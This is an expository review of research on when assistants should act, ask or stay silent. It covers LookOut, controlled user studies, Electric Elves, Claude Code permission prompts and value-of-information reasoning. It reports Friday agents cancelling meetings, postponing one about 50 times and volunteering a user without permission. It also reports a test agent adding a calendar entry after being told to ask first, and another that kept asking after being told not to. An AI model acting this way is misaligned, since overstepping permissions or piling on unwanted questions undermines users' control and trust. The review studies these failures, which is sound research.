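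To try out the list, three evaluators rated nine deployed agents on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and Claude Code +0.43, while the companion service Character.ai averaged −0.36. The lowest-scoring principle was preventing unhealthy dependence, at −1.22. The evidence is weaker than in 2019 because the researchers had used their own evaluations of agents to refine the principles, and the published rating for each agent and principle is one evaluator's judgment.

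Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that mixed-initiative systems decide well how to proceed with a task but rarely question whether they have framed it correctly. Suppose Bob writes, "Can we move Thursday's lunch to Friday?" LookOut would be right to assign a high probability to the reader wanting the calendar, but it might then draft a second lunch when the reader wants to move the existing one. A perfectly calibrated probability would not prevent this, because the mistake is in the list of goals LookOut considers.

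Kaur and colleagues propose to regulate an agent's *commitment*, meaning how consequential and hard to reverse its actions are. The less an agent can justifiably claim to understand, the more easily people should be able to undo its actions. Horvitz's rule can account for part of this by giving a very low utility to an unwanted action that nobody can undo. But people can't assign a utility to an outcome they haven't thought of, so the proposal adds something to the rule. LookOut was cautious by this standard, since it left saving the appointment to the user.

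The proposal has a gap, because an agent that doesn't know it has misunderstood the task has no obvious reason to become more careful. Kaur and colleagues list how to detect failing understanding among their open research questions, and they report no experiment. Until someone solves that problem, the practical way to apply their advice is to keep actions reversible even when the agent seems sure.

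### Does guessing take away the user's control?

In the 1990s debate, Shneiderman called for predictable software that leaves people in charge. This leads to an objection to all twelve principles, because a program that infers users' goals is harder to predict, however good its guesses are.

An incident at the second debate gave Shneiderman an example, which he added in a note when he and Maes published the excerpts. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat photographed the debate with that camera, not knowing that it focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the center of the frame. It focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman thought the blame might lie partly with himself for not explaining the camera, partly with Wexelblat, and partly with the manufacturer, whose design gave too little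 feedback.

Principle 6 provides a reply. LookOut's user can summon the service when it fails to appear and dismiss it when it shouldn't have appeared, so the user can always override a wrong guess. In his later writing on human-centered AI, Shneiderman argues that a design can combine high automation with high human control, which makes this reply easier to accept.

The reply works only for mistakes that people notice, because being able to stop a service doesn't protect them if they don't know that something is wrong. A calendar window that opens over the good-luck message is obvious, and one click closes it. Wexelblat could have stopped using the autofocus at any time, but he didn't know that the pictures were blurred. A LookOut draft for the wrong Wednesday can go unnoticed in the same way.

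Principle 6 also gives control back to the user, but it doesn't make LookOut's behavior predictable again. The user can't see the weights behind LookOut's probability, and under principle 12 those weights change. Following principle 4 fully would make LookOut even less predictable, since the same message might open the calendar on a large monitor but produce only a question on a small one. Explanations could help, but the guideline on making clear why a system did something was among the most violated in the 2019 test.

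There is some evidence that the loss matters. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to put consistent behavior ahead of accuracy, mainly because of an experiment by Daronnat and colleagues in which people worked with an agent in real time. People could adapt to errors that followed a pattern, but not to random ones. Horvitz's calculation scores each decision separately, so it doesn't account for how easy the system's behavior is to learn.

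LookOut's user-set thresholds were a partial remedy. They gave more control than one participant in the 2019 test found in an email service, where the only choice was to turn the filter on or off. If the user also leaves learning off, LookOut treats the same message the same way every time, so a person can learn how it behaves.

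## Controlled experiments on false alarms and missed requests

Horvitz reported no measurements to support LookOut's default utilities for unwanted and missed offers. The closest test came twenty years later. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of a meeting detector that made the same number of mistakes, but one mostly raised false alarms and the other mostly missed requests.

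### Two assistants, equally accurate

The detector, called the Scheduling Assistant, ran in a web page that looked like an Outlook inbox. When it found a meeting request, it highlighted the sentence containing it. Clicking the highlight opened a dialog with the date and time already worked out, ready to add to the calendar. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to spot it, press the reply button and enter the date and time by hand.

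Each participant handled 20 messages from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers used only messages that two people had independently labeled the same way, so participants had little reason to dispute what counted as a request. In a pretest, people expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% to disappoint participants, because they also wanted to test ways of preparing people for a flawed product.

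| Number of messages | High Recall version | High Precision version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other messages left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Needless highlights (false positives) | 8 | 2 |
| Requests missed (false negatives) | 2 | 8 |

Kocielnik and colleagues expected people to prefer the High Precision version. Practitioners commonly believed that false positives do more damage, because users see them. A viewer notices when a film service recommends a bad film, but not when it fails to recommend a good one.

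The researchers recruited 400 people through an internal platform for small paid tasks and kept the 325 who passed an attention check. Users of the High Recall version rated its accuracy at 7.09 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.75 for the High Precision version. Acceptance, an average of five questions about topics such as future use, helpfulness and annoyance, was 5.65 out of 7 for the High Recall version and 5.12 for the High Precision version. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001) and moderate in size, at about 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations.

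The accuracy ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because the ends of the scale were labeled "Never correctly detects meetings" and "Always correctly detects meeting," which describes the share of real requests found, not overall accuracy. That share was 71% in the High Recall version and 38% in the High Precision version, so a person who took the labels literally should have rated the High Recall version higher. The acceptance scores don't have this problem.

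Both results also share another confound. The counts in the table imply that people with the High Recall version had 7 real requests among their 20 messages, while people with the High Precision version had 13. The High Precision group therefore had nearly twice as many meetings to schedule, eight of them by hand, and may have blamed the assistant for the extra work. Giving both groups ten requests and ten other messages would have avoided this. One version could have made eight false positives and two false negatives, and the other the reverse, with both still 50% accurate.

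### What the result implies for the utilities

Let H be the harm of a needless highlight and B the loss from a missed request. Compared with a perfect assistant, the High Recall version cost its users 8H + 2B, and the High Precision version cost them 2H + 8B. If people are more willing to accept the version that costs them less, then

8H + 2B < 2H + 8B

and so H < B. The threshold p* = H / (H + B) must then be below 0.5, which means the assistant should highlight some sentences that probably aren't requests. With only two versions to compare, the experiment can't determine how far below 0.5 the threshold should be.

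Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the result comes from the difference in effort needed to recover from the two kinds of mistake. A person can ignore a needless highlight after a glance, but after a missed request they have to read more carefully and enter the meeting by hand. If a glance takes three seconds and manual entry thirty, the threshold p* is about 0.09. These times are invented, and the researchers didn't test their explanation. To do so, they would have had to make one kind of mistake harder or easier to fix and see whether acceptance changed.

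The explanation also limits what the experiment implies for LookOut. A highlight doesn't cover anything on the screen, require an answer or change the calendar. Its nearest equivalent in LookOut is the red check mark on the tray icon, and the experiment gives good reason to show such marks freely. It provides no evidence that people would tolerate a calendar window opening over a message they are reading, let alone an appointment being saved automatically. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend favoring false positives only in passive systems where the user makes the final decision and can easily ignore a bad suggestion.

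The borrowed inbox also limits the findings, because requests made up 35% or 65% of its messages, far more than in most people's mail. If only 10 of a person's 100 daily messages were requests and each version kept its error rates from the experiment, the High Recall version would highlight 55 messages needlessly and find 7 requests, while the High Precision version would highlight 26 needlessly and find 4. The High Recall version would therefore add about nine needless highlights for each extra request it found, compared with one in the experiment. It would still be the better choice if manual entry were more than nine times as bad as a glance, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

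Participants also had no real appointments to miss, and they had to deal with every message, so they could catch requests the assistant missed. Someone who relies on highlights may skim past an unmarked request, which would make false negatives worse than they were in this study. False positives could also be worse in daily use, because a person who sees dozens of needless highlights a day may stop looking at them. Both habits take time to form, and the session lasted about ten minutes.

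### A slider for the threshold

Kocielnik and colleagues tested three ways of adjusting people's expectations before they used the assistant. The first was a gauge showing that the assistant was right about 50% of the time. The second was an explanation that used four example sentences, from an obvious request to an obvious non-request, and showed how the assistant classified each. The third was a slider for the detection threshold, from fewer detections with some missed requests to more detections with some false alarms.

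In a preliminary study of 150 people, 116 of whom passed the attention check, each design had its intended effect. People who saw the gauge expected an accuracy of 6.77 out of 10, compared with 7.92 for those who didn't. The examples raised people's sense of understanding the assistant from 5.44 to 5.90 out of 7, and the slider raised their sense of control from 4.67 to 5.62. Of the people who had the slider, 87% moved it. The researchers don't report where people left it, which would have directly measured the balance people wanted.

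In the main experiment, the designs helped only people with the High Precision version. Their acceptance averaged 4.56 with no preparation and 5.23 with one of the three designs. People with the High Recall version were not very disappointed initially, and preparing them made no significant difference. The slider seemed to work best. Acceptance fell over the task by 0.17 points among High Precision users who had the slider and by 0.81 points among those with no preparation. But these groups had only 18 and 23 people, and the differences among the three designs were not significant.

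The slider apparently did not change the mistakes people then saw, since the researchers had fixed those for each version. If so, people became more forgiving because they felt in control, or because they learned from the slider that fewer false alarms mean more missed requests. LookOut's threshold settings did change its behavior. The experiment is therefore evidence that people like having such a control, but not that they would set it well.

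### One threshold for every situation

A calendar assistant can do more than highlight requests. Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, describe a user who proposes a Saturday meeting to a group that includes someone who never comes on Saturdays. An agent that has noticed this can warn the user, suggest another date, act on the user's behalf or do nothing. It can also interrupt the user or leave a quiet notification.

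A survey covered 42 people who had used software agents, some of them only the assistants in Microsoft Office. Of these, 76% accepted interruptions only if the reason was important and relevant to them, 14% never accepted them, and 10% didn't mind them. Sixty percent could name situations in which they clearly preferred one kind of help.

Schiaffino and Amandi then built an algorithm called WATSON, for "Warning, Action, Suggestion, or Nothing," to learn these preferences from records of past help. Each record holds the situation, what the agent did, whether it interrupted, what the user was working on and how the user reacted. WATSON looks for patterns, such as a user who receives a quiet notification about a meeting in the office and asks the agent to interrupt next time. It gives each pattern a certainty:

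0.7 × (share of records with the pattern) + 0.15 × (share of related evidence that agrees) − 0.15 × (share that disagrees)

In their example, 60% of the records show the pattern and all the related evidence agrees, so the certainty is 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57. This is above the cutoff of 0.2, so the agent starts interrupting in that situation. When it has no pattern, it relies instead on its confidence in the help it could give.

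The researchers compared WATSON with an agent that always relied on confidence, the approach Maes had made popular. They used 39 sets of records, each with 30 to 125 interactions, covering four situations: a new event, two overlapping events, too little time to travel between events, and work scheduled on a holiday. WATSON 70% of the time chose the kind of help the user wanted, compared with 60% for the confidence-based agent.

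The gap was clearest when a problem came up often and the user wanted only a warning. The confidence-based agent had seen the problem many times, so it was confident of the solution and suggested it or carried it out. But an agent can be sure of the right answer without being sure that the user wants it. For example, someone may be happy for software to move a lunch that clashes with another lunch, but want only a warning when a meeting clashes with one of the boss's, even if the new time is obvious.

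This counts against using one confidence threshold in every situation, but not against Horvitz's rule, which can use different utilities for the lunch and the boss's meeting. Those utilities are hard to find. WATSON avoids this problem by learning directly from people's reactions which kind of help they prefer, without estimating how much worse one mistake is than another.

The 10-point advantage is suggestive at best. Schiaffino and Amandi interviewed 12 of the 42 people about their preferences, built the records from the answers, and then graded both agents against the same stated preferences. WATSON therefore learned from data that matched the preferences used to grade it. Real users are less consistent and, like the clinicians who misjudged their own treatment thresholds, may want something other than what they say. The article includes no significance test. It also weights every mistake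 equally, so an unneeded warning counts as much as an unwanted change to the calendar.

### Making an assistant more or less forward

More recent experiments have changed how readily an assistant steps in while people are working. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, gave 32 people general-knowledge questions and used their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin to estimate when they were struggling. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, a pop-up offered an explanation from a language model. After each question, the threshold fell by four steps if the person had answered wrongly without an offer, and rose by four if they had refused an offer and answered correctly. Other outcomes moved it by less.

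Everyone also worked with a version that reversed these adjustments and one that made random ones, with 20 questions for each.

| How the threshold moved | Correct answers | Needed help but got no offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the person's needs | 62% | 21% | 67.6% |
| In the opposite direction | 51% | 44% | 38.8% |
| At random | 55% | 43% | 44.4% |

The number of offers did not differ significantly (11 to 14 per 20 questions), so the gain probably came from making offers on the right questions. This supports adjusting a threshold after both kinds of mistake. But the experiment had no version with a fixed threshold, so adjusting in the right direction may work better than adjusting in the wrong one but no better than not adjusting. A quiz also makes it easy to adjust the threshold because the program can detect immediately whether the person needed help, whereas LookOut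 would have had to wait to see whether the user opened the calendar.

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an experiment presented at CHI in 2025, tested what happens when easy-to-ignore suggestions become frequent. In it, 65 students worked on programming tasks for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for another 20 with one of three assistants that also made unrequested suggestions. Each suggestion appeared in the chat panel as a one-sentence summary that the student could open or ignore. One assistant waited at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions and showed three at a time, while a "persistent" one waited 5 seconds and showed five.

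Students passed 18% more of the tests on their code with the patient assistant than with ordinary chat, and 11.6% more with the persistent one, though given the margins of error, chance could explain the difference between the two assistants. Students' preferences differed more clearly, with 90% preferring the patient assistant to ordinary chat and only 47% preferring the persistent one (p = 0.005). They called the persistent version distracting and annoying. The researchers had also removed some guiding prompts from it, so the frequency of its suggestions may not be the only cause.

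This qualifies the inbox result. Ignoring one summary takes as little effort as ignoring one highlight, but a steady stream of summaries turned about half the students against an assistant that was still helping them. So H seems to rise with the number of recent offers. The students spent 20 minutes on assigned tasks, so the study doesn't show how quickly H rises for people doing their own work, or whether they would eventually stop noticing the suggestions.

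### Does asking first make help more welcome?

Horvitz expected a needless question to bother people less than a needless action. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, compared the two in a preregistered experiment with 571 American workers. Participants imagined preparing a presentation in PowerPoint with an AI add-on. In one version, they asked it for help. In another, it offered to work on ideas and asked whether to proceed, and in a third, it said it had already drafted the presentation. Participants then rated how willing they were to accept the help and how much it threatened their sense of competence.

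| The add-on | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for a request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Offered and asked permission | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Provided a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unasked help felt more threatening than requested help, and asking permission did not reduce the threat. The small difference in threat between offering help and providing it was not significant (p = 0.518). If the same were true of LookOut, its dialog would never be worth showing, because a question that bothers people as much as an unwanted action (b = H) can't meet the condition for asking, a/B + b/H < 1.

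There is good reason to doubt that this holds for LookOut. A presentation tests a person's ability, which is partly why Harari and Amir chose it, but few people take pride in entering a lunch appointment in a calendar. The participants also only read a description and had no draft to check or delete, so the experiment leaves out most of the practical harm of an unwanted action.

An experiment on trust had a different result on acting without permission. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, had 30 people read logs of agents at work over a simulated week and rate their trust from 1 to 5. In one log, a user taking a language class tells an agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking, at a free time and with the right details.

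Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped following the user's wishes about permission, even though its work was correct. When an agent went back to following them, trust rose by only 1.27. The researchers also asked people to choose between a flawed result from an agent that respected those wishes and a perfect result from one that didn't. People chose the flawed result 68.3% of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking.

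So people tolerate needless questions more readily than needless actions, as Horvitz assumed, at least when the user has made the rule clear. But the agent on day 4 disobeyed an instruction, which is worse than guessing wrongly about someone who has given none. It was like a LookOut that opens the calendar at a probability of 0.6 after its user has set the threshold at 0.9. Too many questions also led one participant to stop trusting an agent, which kept seeking approval after the user had told it not to.

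People can also set such limits separately from what the software may observe. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that watches a person explore a data dashboard and chooses between helping, asking and staying silent. In a qualitative study with 16 people and no control group, participants could let it keep watching and listening while restricting it to questions or to silence. It also showed them some of the times it had decided not to step in, and why, which helped them work out what its silence meant and disagree with it. Showing these decisions would suit a scheduling assistant too. Users can see a needless offer, but a user who overlooks a meeting request can't know that the assistant missed it too unless it keeps a list of the messages it passed over.

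## Electric Elves: seven months of office use

The assistants in these experiments mostly served one person, who was at the screen when a question appeared. In an office, users are often away from their desks, and colleagues may be waiting for their decisions. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute faced both problems in 2000, when they began running software agents for themselves around the clock.

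Each person using Electric Elves had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. In *Electric Elves*, Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues describe how Friday tracked its user's whereabouts from the calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building, and a GPS receiver on a Palm handheld outside it. It could reach the user through a workstation window, a mobile phone or the Palm. The agents also tracked visitors' flights, found speakers for research meetings and faxed lunch orders to restaurants. They ordered lunch so often that the owner of a local Subway talked about having to market to computers.

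Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was what to do when a meeting was about to start and the user might not be there. Friday could tell the other attendees' agents that the user was or wasn't coming, ask the user, or postpone the meeting, an option with no equivalent in LookOut. Postponing gave the user time to answer or arrive but disrupted everyone else's schedule.

### Decision trees and a five-minute limit

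*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) explains how the first version worked. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the user is in the office, in which each result leads to another test or to a final answer. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it or leave the decision to the user.

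Early tests went well, but Friday waited indefinitely whenever it left a decision to a user who didn't reply. Colleagues went to the meeting room and waited without hearing anything. The researchers therefore had Friday do whatever the first tree recommended if the user hadn't answered within five minutes.

They then ran this version continuously, and it failed badly at least four times. The trees did not calculate expected utilities, so the failures do not directly test Horvitz's rule. But each one violated an assumption that is easy to make when a program chooses between acting, asking and staying silent at a single moment.

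Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its examples. Relying on a decision tree meant assuming that every wrong action does about the same harm. That was roughly true of LookOut's unwanted drafts but not of cancelled meetings, and the tree, unlike Horvitz's utilities, could not represent differences in harm.

David Pynadath's agent, Friday, left a decision about the group's weekly research meeting to him because it was a poor judge of the matter. When he hadn't answered after five minutes, it cancelled the meeting, although it knew nothing more than before. The one-moment rule assumes that a question gets an answer. When nobody answered LookOut's dialog, the program could withdraw it and leave the user no worse off. Friday had no harmless way to withdraw its question, because other people were about to set out for the meeting.

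Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each delay was minor when considered alone, but together they added up to about four hours. The rule also didn't account for the fact that the delays inconvenienced the other participants.

Finally, Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out. This time the wrong assumption was that the choice had to be made right away. People took about two days on average to decide whether to present, compared with about five minutes to answer a window on their workstation and an hour to answer the Palm. If a user is equally likely to reply in any minute, as the researchers later assumed, 63% of replies from the workstation would arrive within five minutes, compared with 8% from the Palm and about 0.2% of replies about presentations.

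### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a plan, such as "ask the user, postpone the meeting if there is no reply, then decide alone." They compared plans by how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the user is likely to reply, how much waiting harms others, and the benefits and drawbacks of postponing.

For the plan "ask, then decide alone at time T," the expected utility is

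EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user − W(t)] dt + (chance of no reply by T) × [Q_agent − W(T)]

Q_user and Q_agent are the expected values of the user's decision and the agent's. W(t) is the total harm to others from waiting until time t, and P(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment. The first term covers cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers the rest.

The best value of T comes from differentiating this formula. If the user is equally likely to reply in any minute, the agent should keep waiting as long as

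(chance of a reply in the next minute) × (Q_user − Q_agent) > cost of waiting that minute

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the best time to stop waiting varies. In this example, the penalty for waiting starts at 0.25 a minute and doubles every five minutes.

| How Friday reaches the user | User's decision is worth 10 more than Friday's | User's decision is worth 60 more |
|---|---|---|
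| Workstation (average reply in 5 minutes) | 15 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Palm (average reply in an hour) | Don't wait at all | 10 minutes |

No single time limit suits all four cases. A time limit makes sense only if the waiting cost grows faster and faster. If it grew at a constant rate, the inequality would have the same result at every moment, and Friday should either decide at once or wait forever.

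Postponing a meeting by 15 minutes temporarily reduces the harm of having no decision to what it was 15 minutes earlier. Scerri and colleagues found that postponing helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply. The extra time doesn't help if the user would have answered quickly anyway or won't answer at all.

They also calculated expected utilities for typical meetings, using rough estimates of the four quantities.

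| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

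Most of the gain comes from asking and being ready to take the decision back. Postponing in the middle of the plan adds almost nothing in these cases and sometimes does harm. Asking and waiting indefinitely, as the earliest version did, scored −277 in the first row and far worse in the others. These scores are so low because the researchers assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, whereas real colleagues would give up and go back to their desks.

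### The Markov decision process

The new Friday used a *Markov decision process* (MDP) to choose plans as circumstances changed. An MDP describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how it came about. An algorithm uses this description to calculate the best action in every state, taking likely future rewards into account. The resulting list, which pairs each state with its best action, is called a *policy*.

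Friday's process for a single meeting had 2,800 states, which combined features such as the user's location, the time relative to the meeting and any reply. The rewards favored a meeting that took place with the user present. Friday lost reward for keeping people waiting, moving the meeting or contacting the user, and it lost more for a phone message than for a window on the workstation.

In one policy that Chalupsky and colleagues describe, if the user hasn't arrived five minutes before a meeting starts, Friday asks the user what to do. At the starting time it keeps waiting for an answer. If the user is still missing five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

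Scerri and colleagues credit this kind of planning ahead with preventing another run of 50 postponements, because one long delay scores better than many short ones. But they also gave the fourth postponement of any meeting an infinite penalty. That penalty would have prevented such a run by itself, so we can't tell from the record how much the planning contributed.

The new policies also postponed meetings more readily than one would expect from the table. In four of the six situations the researchers compared, Friday's policy was to postpone the meeting twice before asking its user anything. The researchers explain that this gave Friday time to reduce uncertainty, but colleagues might have preferred it to ask first rather than reschedule them twice.

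Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how much the delay affects other people. Under Horvitz's one-moment rule, if a question is always equally annoying, asking becomes more attractive as both kinds of mistake get worse. Scerri and colleagues increased the penalty for keeping co-workers waiting and found that the number of states in which Friday would ask rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, Friday could safely decide alone, and when it was very high, Friday couldn't risk waiting for a user who might not reply. An assistant using Horvitz's rule would keep asking when the penalty was very high, which is when a question does the most harm.

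Users could overrule the calculation with constraints. Some forbade Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime, and others required it to ask when they knew they would answer. These constraints resemble LookOut's user-set thresholds, but they apply to specific situations that a person can name, so users didn't have to think in probabilities. Users supplied ten constraints in total. For one meeting, these removed 1,180 of 2,760 states, leaving 1,580 for the process to consider.

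### What the seven months showed

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and five to ten Friday agents were usually running at a time. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own.

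Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals for the same system. They count 1,128 monitored meetings, of which 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. By that count, only a quarter of the meetings moved, and the agents made 81% of the changes. The two groups may have counted cancellations or shared meetings differently. In both sets of figures, agents and people each made many of the decisions, but neither set gives a reliable rate.

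The results were clearer for the speaker auctions. Agents bid by stating whether their users were able and willing to present, and the system chose the winner by itself in five of the seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues list. People stepped in for the other two, once because a visitor was speaking. Conditions varied so little from week to week that a fixed rule was enough. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. When they replayed three auctions from the logs, the two versions closed them within hours of each other.

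The group exchanged very few emails about late arrivals once the agents were running. After the researchers replaced the decision trees, the agents never repeated the four serious failures, and the remaining errors were mostly questions that came a few minutes too early. But people disliked having their locations posted on a web page, and they worried about the credit card numbers the agents used to buy lunch.

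Friday had no direct estimate of when its user would arrive, so its decision process relied on the user's location. The published comparison distinguishes only the office, the meeting place and anywhere outside the department. If Friday used only these categories, it could not tell a user crossing the parking lot from one across town. Although the software was supposed to adapt to its users, some of them started arriving a minute or two early, in case their agents decided they were late and moved the meeting.

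They had reason to be wary, because a policy can switch abruptly. In the example above, Friday does nothing visible at the starting time and then, five minutes later, moves everyone's meeting. When Scerri and colleagues varied how long users took to reply, the number of states in which Friday asked stayed nearly flat and then dropped quickly. They had set the main parameters in stable regions, so small errors in their values should have mattered little. But users couldn't see where the policy would switch, and Shneiderman had warned about this loss of predictability.

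Electric Elves had no comparison group, but it still showed that such a system could run for months in a real office and that people would keep using it. Deployments like this are also very good at exposing failures nobody thought to test for, since one cancelled meeting with the director is enough to prove that the design permits such a mistake. A laboratory study with paid volunteers at their screens would probably not have revealed the problem of users not answering the system's questions.

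The seven months of use can't show how much of the benefit came from the decision process. The group might have done as well with an agent that always asked five minutes before a meeting and postponed it once if nobody replied. The researchers could have tested this by assigning each meeting at random to one version or the other. They compare the new system with the old one, but they don't report how many decisions the old one made, so its failure rate can't be calculated from its four failures. Even if all of the nearly 700 meetings came after the change, a perfect record over that many would be consistent with a serious failure in one meeting out of 230. The users were also the group that built the system, including Tambe, Pynadath and Scerri. They may have been more patient with it than other people would be.

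### Confirmation prompts in 2026

Agents now work for far more people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, to report how often it stops to ask. At the time, its default setting required the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in.

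Claude Code also stops on its own to consult the user. It did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself sorted the reasons for these stops into categories. In 35% of them Claude Code offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it needed to clarify a vague request, and in only 11% it asked for approval before acting, as LookOut did. It is unknown whether these were the right moments to stop, and Anthropic says some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

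Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval.

Under the ask/act threshold for questions that are always equally annoying, 1 − k/H, a prompt with a 97% approval rate is worth showing only if the unwanted action would be more than 33 times as bad as the interruption. Deleting a database easily meets that condition, but listing the files in a folder doesn't. For plans, asking is worthwhile if a bad plan is more than about 2.6 times as bad as the interruption. A program that asks about every command at the same threshold therefore interrupts its users mostly with questions that aren't worth asking.

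This calculation treats approval as a sign that the user wanted the action, but people may just be clicking "yes." Field data can't distinguish these cases, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

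Horvitz's dialog treated the user's answer as final. If people approve dangerous commands 86% of the time, asking them adds very little protection, and each unnecessary question appears to make the next one less useful. However, the testers were not risking their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files.

Claude Code's newer "auto mode" asks for approval much less often. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Like Friday's policies, this hands control back and forth, but its limits are fixed rather than calculated. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%.

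Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic was also announcing a product change that these results supported.

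The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow people down, but the figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from blocks of harmless commands.

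## Language-model agents that weigh asking against acting

LookOut had one question to ask, roughly "Would you like to see the calendar?", and one service to offer afterward. A language-model agent told to "book a flight to London" could choose among many flights and ask about the budget, departure time, airline or number of stops. No designer can set a utility in advance for every question the agent might ask, so the agent needs a way to calculate each question's value.

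### What a question is worth

Decision theorists worked out how to calculate the *value of information* long before LookOut. It is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision that follows, before subtracting the cost of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the calculation to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

Let θ stand for what the user really wants, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives to each possibility, and U(θ,a) for the utility of action a to a user who wants θ. If the agent acts at once, the best it can expect is

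V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) × U(θ,a)

Suppose that it asks question q first. Each possible answer y would change its probabilities to b_y, and it would then choose the best action for those. It doesn't know which answer it will get, so it averages over them:

V_after(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y)

The value of information is VoI(q) = V_after(q) − V(b). If the probabilities are right, it is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. It is zero when the same action is best whatever the user replies. If asking a question lowers utility by c, the agent should find the question with the highest VoI(q) − c, ask it if that value is above zero, and otherwise act.

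In an invented example, an assistant is about to add a lunch with Bob to the calendar. It thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob means Thursday and a 20% chance that he means Friday. It also can't tell which of two equally likely projects the lunch is about, which affects only the title of the entry. An entry on the right day is worth 1 with the right title and 0.98 with the wrong one, and an entry on the wrong day is worth nothing. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.79. Knowing the day would raise it to 0.99, so asking about the day is worth about 0.20. Knowing the project would raise it only to 0.80, so asking about the project is worth less than 0.01. If asking a question reduces utility by 0.05, the assistant should ask about the day and guess the title.

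The example also shows why an agent shouldn't always ask the question that would reduce its uncertainty most. The two projects are equally likely, so learning which one is right removes one bit of uncertainty, while learning the day removes only 0.72 bits. A program that ranks questions by expected information gain, a common method, would therefore ask about the project. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) criticize the method for this reason in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

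LookOut's dialog is the simplest case of the same calculation. In the earlier worked example, utility is 1 when a user who wants the calendar gets it or a user who wants nothing is left alone. A truthful answer always leads to one of those outcomes, so V_after is 1. When the probability that the user wants the calendar is 0.6, the better of the other two options is acting, at 0.72, so the answer is worth 0.28. The dialog has a utility of 0.82 for a user who wants the service and 0.72 for one who doesn't, so asking lowers utility by 0.18 or 0.28, an average of 0.22 at this probability. The net value is 0.06, the margin by which asking beat acting in the table.

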